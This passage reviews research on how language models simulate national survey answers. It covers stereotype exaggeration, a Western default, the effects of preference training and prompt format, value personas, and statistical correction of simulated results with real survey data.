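People have more reason to write about what is unusual in a country than about what it shares with its neighbours. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) describes mathematically how a focus on differences distorts people's judgement. It calls a trait representative of a group if the trait is more common there than in a comparison group, and it assumes that people give representative traits too much weight. For example, only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, and the state's age distribution is very similar to that of the United States. But Florida differs most from the rest of the country in this age bracket, so people picture Floridians as old.

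The theory allows several ways of adding the extra weight. One of them multiplies an answer's share in the group by its ratio to the share in the comparison group, raised to a power θ:

weight = share in group × (share in group / share in comparison group)^θ

Dividing each weight by the total makes the shares add up to 100% again. A θ of 0 gives an accurate picture, and a larger θ gives a stronger stereotype.

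Suppose 60% of people in one country disapprove of divorce and 50% in another. With θ = 1, the weights for the first country are 0.6 × 0.6/0.5 = 0.72 for disapproval and 0.4 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.32 for approval. Disapproval therefore gets 0.72/1.04, or 69%. The same calculation gives 40% for the second country. The real gap of 10 points becomes 29 points. With θ = 0.5, the gap would be about 20 points.

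If the answers in both countries follow bell curves of the same width, the formula multiplies the gap between the averages by 1 + 2θ and leaves the within-country spread unchanged. Another version of the theory drops the least representative answers, which often narrows the spread as well. Both versions predict a between-country spread ratio (B) above 1. Eriksson and colleagues found ratios below 0.5 for everyday norms, so the effect the theory describes can't be the main influence on models' national averages for those norms. The theory fits better with the exaggerated gaps between political and educational groups in some simulations of individuals.

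The evidence from people is fairly good. Bordalo and colleagues reanalysed Graham and his co-authors' data on American liberals and conservatives. Participants exaggerated the gap between the groups more on issues where one end of the scale was more representative of one group. In a simplified version of the theory, people move each group's average away from the other's by a fixed fraction of the real gap. Participants imagined a gap about two and a half times the real one, which would correspond to a fraction of about three-quarters.

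The theory is still conjecture for language models. Eriksson found that models track societies best on behaviour people call vulgar, which suggests that models learn from what people choose to write about. Hullman and colleagues also describe an experiment by a different Wang and colleagues (2025), in which models answered questions such as what it is like to have a certain identity. The answers resembled what outsiders expected of a group more than what its members said. This suggests that models learn groups' reputations, which could come from prejudice or old information as easily as from real differences.

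A better test would change the comparison group, because the theory predicts that this changes the stereotype. Bordalo and colleagues showed people 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to a group of boys. When the boys wore the same colours, 35% of participants thought the less common colour among the girls was the most common. When the boys wore blue instead of green, so that only girls wore green, 46% did. Researchers could ask a model about Turkey alongside Sweden, and then alongside Egypt. If its estimate for Turkey moved away from whichever country it was paired with, that would be good evidence that the theory applies to models.

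### Too little local text and a Western default

In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked whether models describe some countries' values more accurately than others. They gave nine open models the profiles of 2,420 population groups in 59 countries. Each group was defined by its country and two other facts, such as age and gender. For 160 World Values Survey questions, they compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of real people who chose it. Their accuracy score is 1 when the two distributions match exactly.

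The models were more accurate about Australia, North America and Europe than about Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy rose with a country's income, internet use and quality of government. Jian and colleagues think scarce data is a likely cause, since poorer countries produce less online text. But compression alone could produce the same pattern, as it could in the study of moral foundations.

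Their main example is open to both readings. About 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, and GLM-4-9B predicted about 40% for both. The team describes this as convergence on the United States, but the prediction is too low for both countries and is nearer the American figure only because that figure is lower. On more than half of all the questions, the prediction for Iraqis was closer to the Americans' answers than to the Iraqis' own. That is better evidence of a pull toward Western answers, although a model with no such leaning would show the same result on about half the questions.

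Adding training text tests the explanation more directly. Jian and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with six versions trained further on English mixed with Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish text. They gave all the models the same training in following instructions. Average accuracy rose for all six languages, so a shortage of text does seem to be part of the problem.

The gains were small, though. In the Arabic-speaking countries, accuracy rose by about 1.6% on average, with a gain of 3.4% for Morocco and a loss of about 1.2% for Jordan. More Arabic text does not necessarily mean more text about Jordan. The study also used one old model and did not report the between-country spread, so it doesn't show whether the extra text made the model's differences between countries larger.

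A model may also have learned about a country but not use that knowledge when prompted in English. Given a choice between freedom and security, 90% of Jordanians choose security and 70% of Americans choose freedom. When Jian and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 72B about Jordanians in English, it put all of its probability on freedom. In Arabic, it put 79% on security. The team chose this example because the two countries differ so sharply, so the result may not be typical.

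Prompts in Arabic, Chinese or Spanish usually improved accuracy across 27 countries, although the Llama 3 models became less accurate when prompted in Arabic. For four of the eight models tested, the improvement was mostly limited to certain language groups, and accuracy for other countries lagged.

### Training on preferred answers

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then turn it into a chatbot by training it on example answers and often on people's choices between answers. This second stage could narrow the range of a model's answers, because a model that always gives the preferred answer does better in training than one that gives it 60% of the time. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* cites several studies, including one by Xiao and colleagues (2025), that found models' outputs often collapse towards the most common answer.

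In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chatbot versions of Llama 3 8B on survey questions. They asked each version how someone from a given country would answer, then compared the probabilities it gave the answer options with the national results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the base model scored 0.765 and the chatbot version 0.613. This fits the idea that the extra training used to turn a base model into a chatbot makes it too sure of one answer.

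However, the base model gave nearly the same distribution of answers for every country, while the chatbot version's answers varied more by country. The extra training may therefore have increased the differences between countries while making the answers less realistic.

Overconfidence alone could make a model exaggerate differences between countries and understate disagreement within them. Suppose a base model assigns a 55% probability to disapproval of divorce in one country and 45% in another. If further training multiplies the log odds by five, the probabilities become 73% and 27%. The gap grows from 10 points to 46, and the model predicts less disagreement within each country, although it has learned nothing new about either.

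The comparison covers all the training between the two versions, so it can't isolate the effect of people's preferences. Jian and colleagues came closer by further training five models that could already follow instructions on preferences, using two different methods. Most of the resulting models were no more accurate than before, and in many of them accuracy varied more across countries. Training on preferences recorded by people usually preserved accuracy better than training on preferences generated by GPT.

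This is evidence that ordinary preference training doesn't correct cultural errors. It doesn't show that such training reduces disagreement within countries, because the team didn't report the spread of answers. Powdthavee's idea that training makes answers about bribery uniform across languages is also unconfirmed. Measuring B and the within-country spread ratio (W) after each stage of one model's training would resolve much of this uncertainty.

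### Scales and answer options

The effect of question format is easier to establish because researchers can change only the format. In Wang's simulation, describing the ends of a scale in words corrected many of the reversed country rankings, so misread scales had caused part of the error.

The order of the answer options matters too. Cao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on survey results and then shuffled the options. Averaged over their five tests, the match with the survey fell from 0.823 to 0.782. This drop is small compared with the benefit of the training, as they note, but naming a randomly chosen country instead of the right one lowered the match to only 0.786. The order of the options therefore mattered about as much as the country, which is a serious problem for anyone measuring differences between countries.

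Other changes in wording seem to matter less. The value-persona study described every scale in words and tried 14 ways of telling a model to answer as someone from a country. One asked for decisive answers because people rarely stay in the middle of every scale, while another told the model to prefer moderate answers when uncertain. The choice of instruction had only a modest effect on the error in national averages.

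### Simulated people with real values

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* tests whether models do better when the description of a person includes their values. It uses the ten survey items that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used to place countries on a cultural map. The map's axes run from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

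A language model first turns each possible answer to these items into a sentence beginning with "You". The researchers then pick real respondents from a country and describe each one with the sentences that match their answers. They give each description to the model being tested, ask it a different survey question, and average the resulting probabilities over the simulated people.

The study covered 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Gemma 4, and used 35 questions. Four of the questions are about whether tax cheating, bribery, divorce and suicide are justifiable. The ten countries and territories were Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana, Jordan and the United Kingdom. All except the United Kingdom are at the edges of the map, which makes this a hard test for models that put countries too close together.

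In most combinations of model and country, these value personas predicted national averages better than the country's name or a demographic description did. The improvement was largest for countries that probably appear rarely in the training data, such as Ghana. Once the description included a person's values, adding the country's name helped only a little. Describing the values in sentences worked much better than listing the survey answers as examples.

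The most accurate versions of those sentences warned the model against reading too much into a single opinion, for instance by saying that someone who opposes homosexuality need not be conservative in other ways. Leaving out such warnings increased the error, which suggests that models caricature people by inferring a whole type of person from one view. Hullman and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that models are less consistent when they portray people whose opinions don't fit their profile, such as a conservative who is open to immigration.

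The study doesn't report the spread between countries. Naming a country moved the models' answers only part of the way to that country's position on the map, so value personas probably lowered the errors by moving the answers for different countries further apart. But they could also have lowered the errors by removing an offset that all the countries shared.

Disagreement within countries improved less. It was greater with value personas than with country names alone, but still far below the survey's. The usual fix is a higher temperature, but this also tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore added a second adjustment that restores the average. If p is the original probability of an answer and r is its number on the scale, the new probability is proportional to

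p^(1/T) × e^(βr)

Here T is the temperature, and β is whatever value keeps the average the same. The table shows the effect on an invented three-point question with T = 2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 4% | 32% | 64% | 2.60 | 0.57 |
| Higher temperature only | 13% | 36% | 51% | 2.38 | 0.70 |
| Higher temperature, average restored | 6% | 28% | 66% | 2.60 | 0.60 |

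The team set the temperature for each question using people's answers to the other questions. This brought the spread of answers much closer to the survey's without changing the averages. Because B stays the same while W rises, the standardised gap between countries shrinks.

But the extra disagreement is random, so the adjustment can give Jordan a realistic mix of answers without showing which Jordanians hold which views.

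The method also needs ten real answers from each person it imitates, so it can't replace a survey in a country where nobody has conducted one. It could predict how people in an existing survey would answer new questions. For that use, the study should have compared it with a conventional program that predicts the new answer from the same ten, but it compares the method only with other prompts. One of the ten items is about homosexuality, and knowing someone's answer to that would help any method predict their view of divorce.

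### Putting survey results in the prompt

Jian and colleagues told the models how a population group had answered three related survey questions, then asked how it would answer a fourth. This improved accuracy for almost every model and made it more even across countries. For GLM-4-9B, the standard deviation of the countries' accuracy scores fell from 4.9% of their mean to 2.6%. None of the other prompt or training changes they tried helped as consistently.

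The results depended on how the researchers chose the three questions. Choosing them by matching words between questions worked well. When Qwen2.5 7B first expanded the question in its own words, the search sometimes found material that led the model back to its original error, as when it predicted how much Mexicans trust people of other nationalities.

Making a model's accuracy more even across countries doesn't guarantee the right distance between them, because its scores could be half a point too low for every permissive country and half a point too high for every strict one. Like value personas, this method needs survey data from the people it simulates.

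### Training on national answers

Cao and colleagues trained seven models on the results of 150 World Values Survey questions from 46 countries, until the probability each model gave an answer was close to the share of people in that country who chose it. They then tested the models on new countries, new questions or both.

All seven improved, but most of the improvement had little to do with the country. The table shows the average match with the survey for the chatbot version of Llama 3 8B.

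| | Match with survey |
|---|---|
| Before training on survey results | 0.613 |
| After training, with a random country named | 0.786 |
| After training, with the right country named | 0.823 |

About four-fifths of the gain remained when the prompt named a random country, and the average across all seven models was about three-quarters. The models had mainly learned how people in general answer such questions. But they also became more responsive to the country. Naming the right one raised the match by 0.026 on average after the training, compared with 0.005 before.

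With the same Llama model, the match was 0.88 to 0.89 for new countries on familiar questions, but only about 0.78 on new questions. This makes the method most useful for a country missing from a survey that other countries have already answered. It doesn't need data from that country, but neither does averaging the answers of neighbouring countries, which can be hard to improve on. The researchers tuned the method on the questions about religion and ethics but didn't test it on them, so the results don't show how well it works on moral questions.

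Even after training, the models' answers differed less between countries than people's do. Training slightly increased the differences in the base version of Llama 3 but reduced them in the chatbot version, which still became more accurate. The training partly rewards similar answers across countries, since guesses near the world average keep errors small.

Disagreement within countries may recover better, because the training uses the whole distribution of answers. For the chatbot version of Llama 3, the Wasserstein distance from the survey fell from 0.136 to 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the paper doesn't report the within-country spread separately. In principle, a model could get this spread almost right without distinguishing between countries. If 10% of the variation in answers lies between countries, a model that predicted the worldwide distribution for every country would show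 no cultural differences, but its W would be √(1/0.9), or 1.05.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Between-country spread | Within-country spread | Survey data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training text in the local language | Slightly better on average | Not reported | Not reported | None |
| Survey results in the prompt | Better for almost every model | Not reported | Not reported | The same group's answers to other questions |
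| Value personas | Better averages in most cases | Not reported | Wider than with country names, but still too narrow | Individual answers from the target country |
| Value personas with calibration | Averages unchanged | Unchanged | Close to the survey | The same, plus the spread of real answers to other questions |
| Training on national answers | Better, especially on familiar questions | Still too small | Not reported separately | Results from other countries |

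Zhong and colleagues found that replacing a demographic profile with a conversation made answers less typical of the group. However, the change also often made answers less accurate about the person.

### Correcting a simulation with real answers

A remedy that works on average can still leave errors in opposite directions for different countries, which distort the gap between them. Hullman and colleagues argue that better prompts and further training can't rule out such errors. They cite Egami and colleagues (2024), who showed a case in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but an estimate based on them was off by about 30%.

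They also warn that a model may have seen the test material during training. This is a particular risk with the World Values Survey, whose results are public. A remedy may then look better on old survey questions than on new ones, so researchers should test it on surveys conducted after the model's training ended.

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration for studies that need firm conclusions. Researchers survey a limited number of people, simulate the same people, and use the difference to correct a much larger simulation:

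corrected average = average of the large simulation + average of (real answer − simulated answer) among the people surveyed

Suppose a large simulation gives an Iraqi average of 5.2 on divorce. Among 300 Iraqis who also took part in a survey, the simulated answers average 5.1 and their real answers average 3.9. Subtracting this 1.2-point difference from 5.2 gives a corrected estimate of 4.0. If the people surveyed are a random sample of the population, errors in the model don't bias this estimate.

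The method still requires a survey, and the number of interviews it saves depends on how well the simulation predicts individuals. Even in the most efficient version, with unlimited simulated answers, n real respondents are only as informative as n / (1 − ρ²) respondents without the simulation, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. In Wang's simulation, that correlation was 0.028 within countries, so 1,000 interviews would be as informative as about 1,001. A simple regression on five personal facts achieved a correlation of 0.21, which would raise that number to about 1,046.
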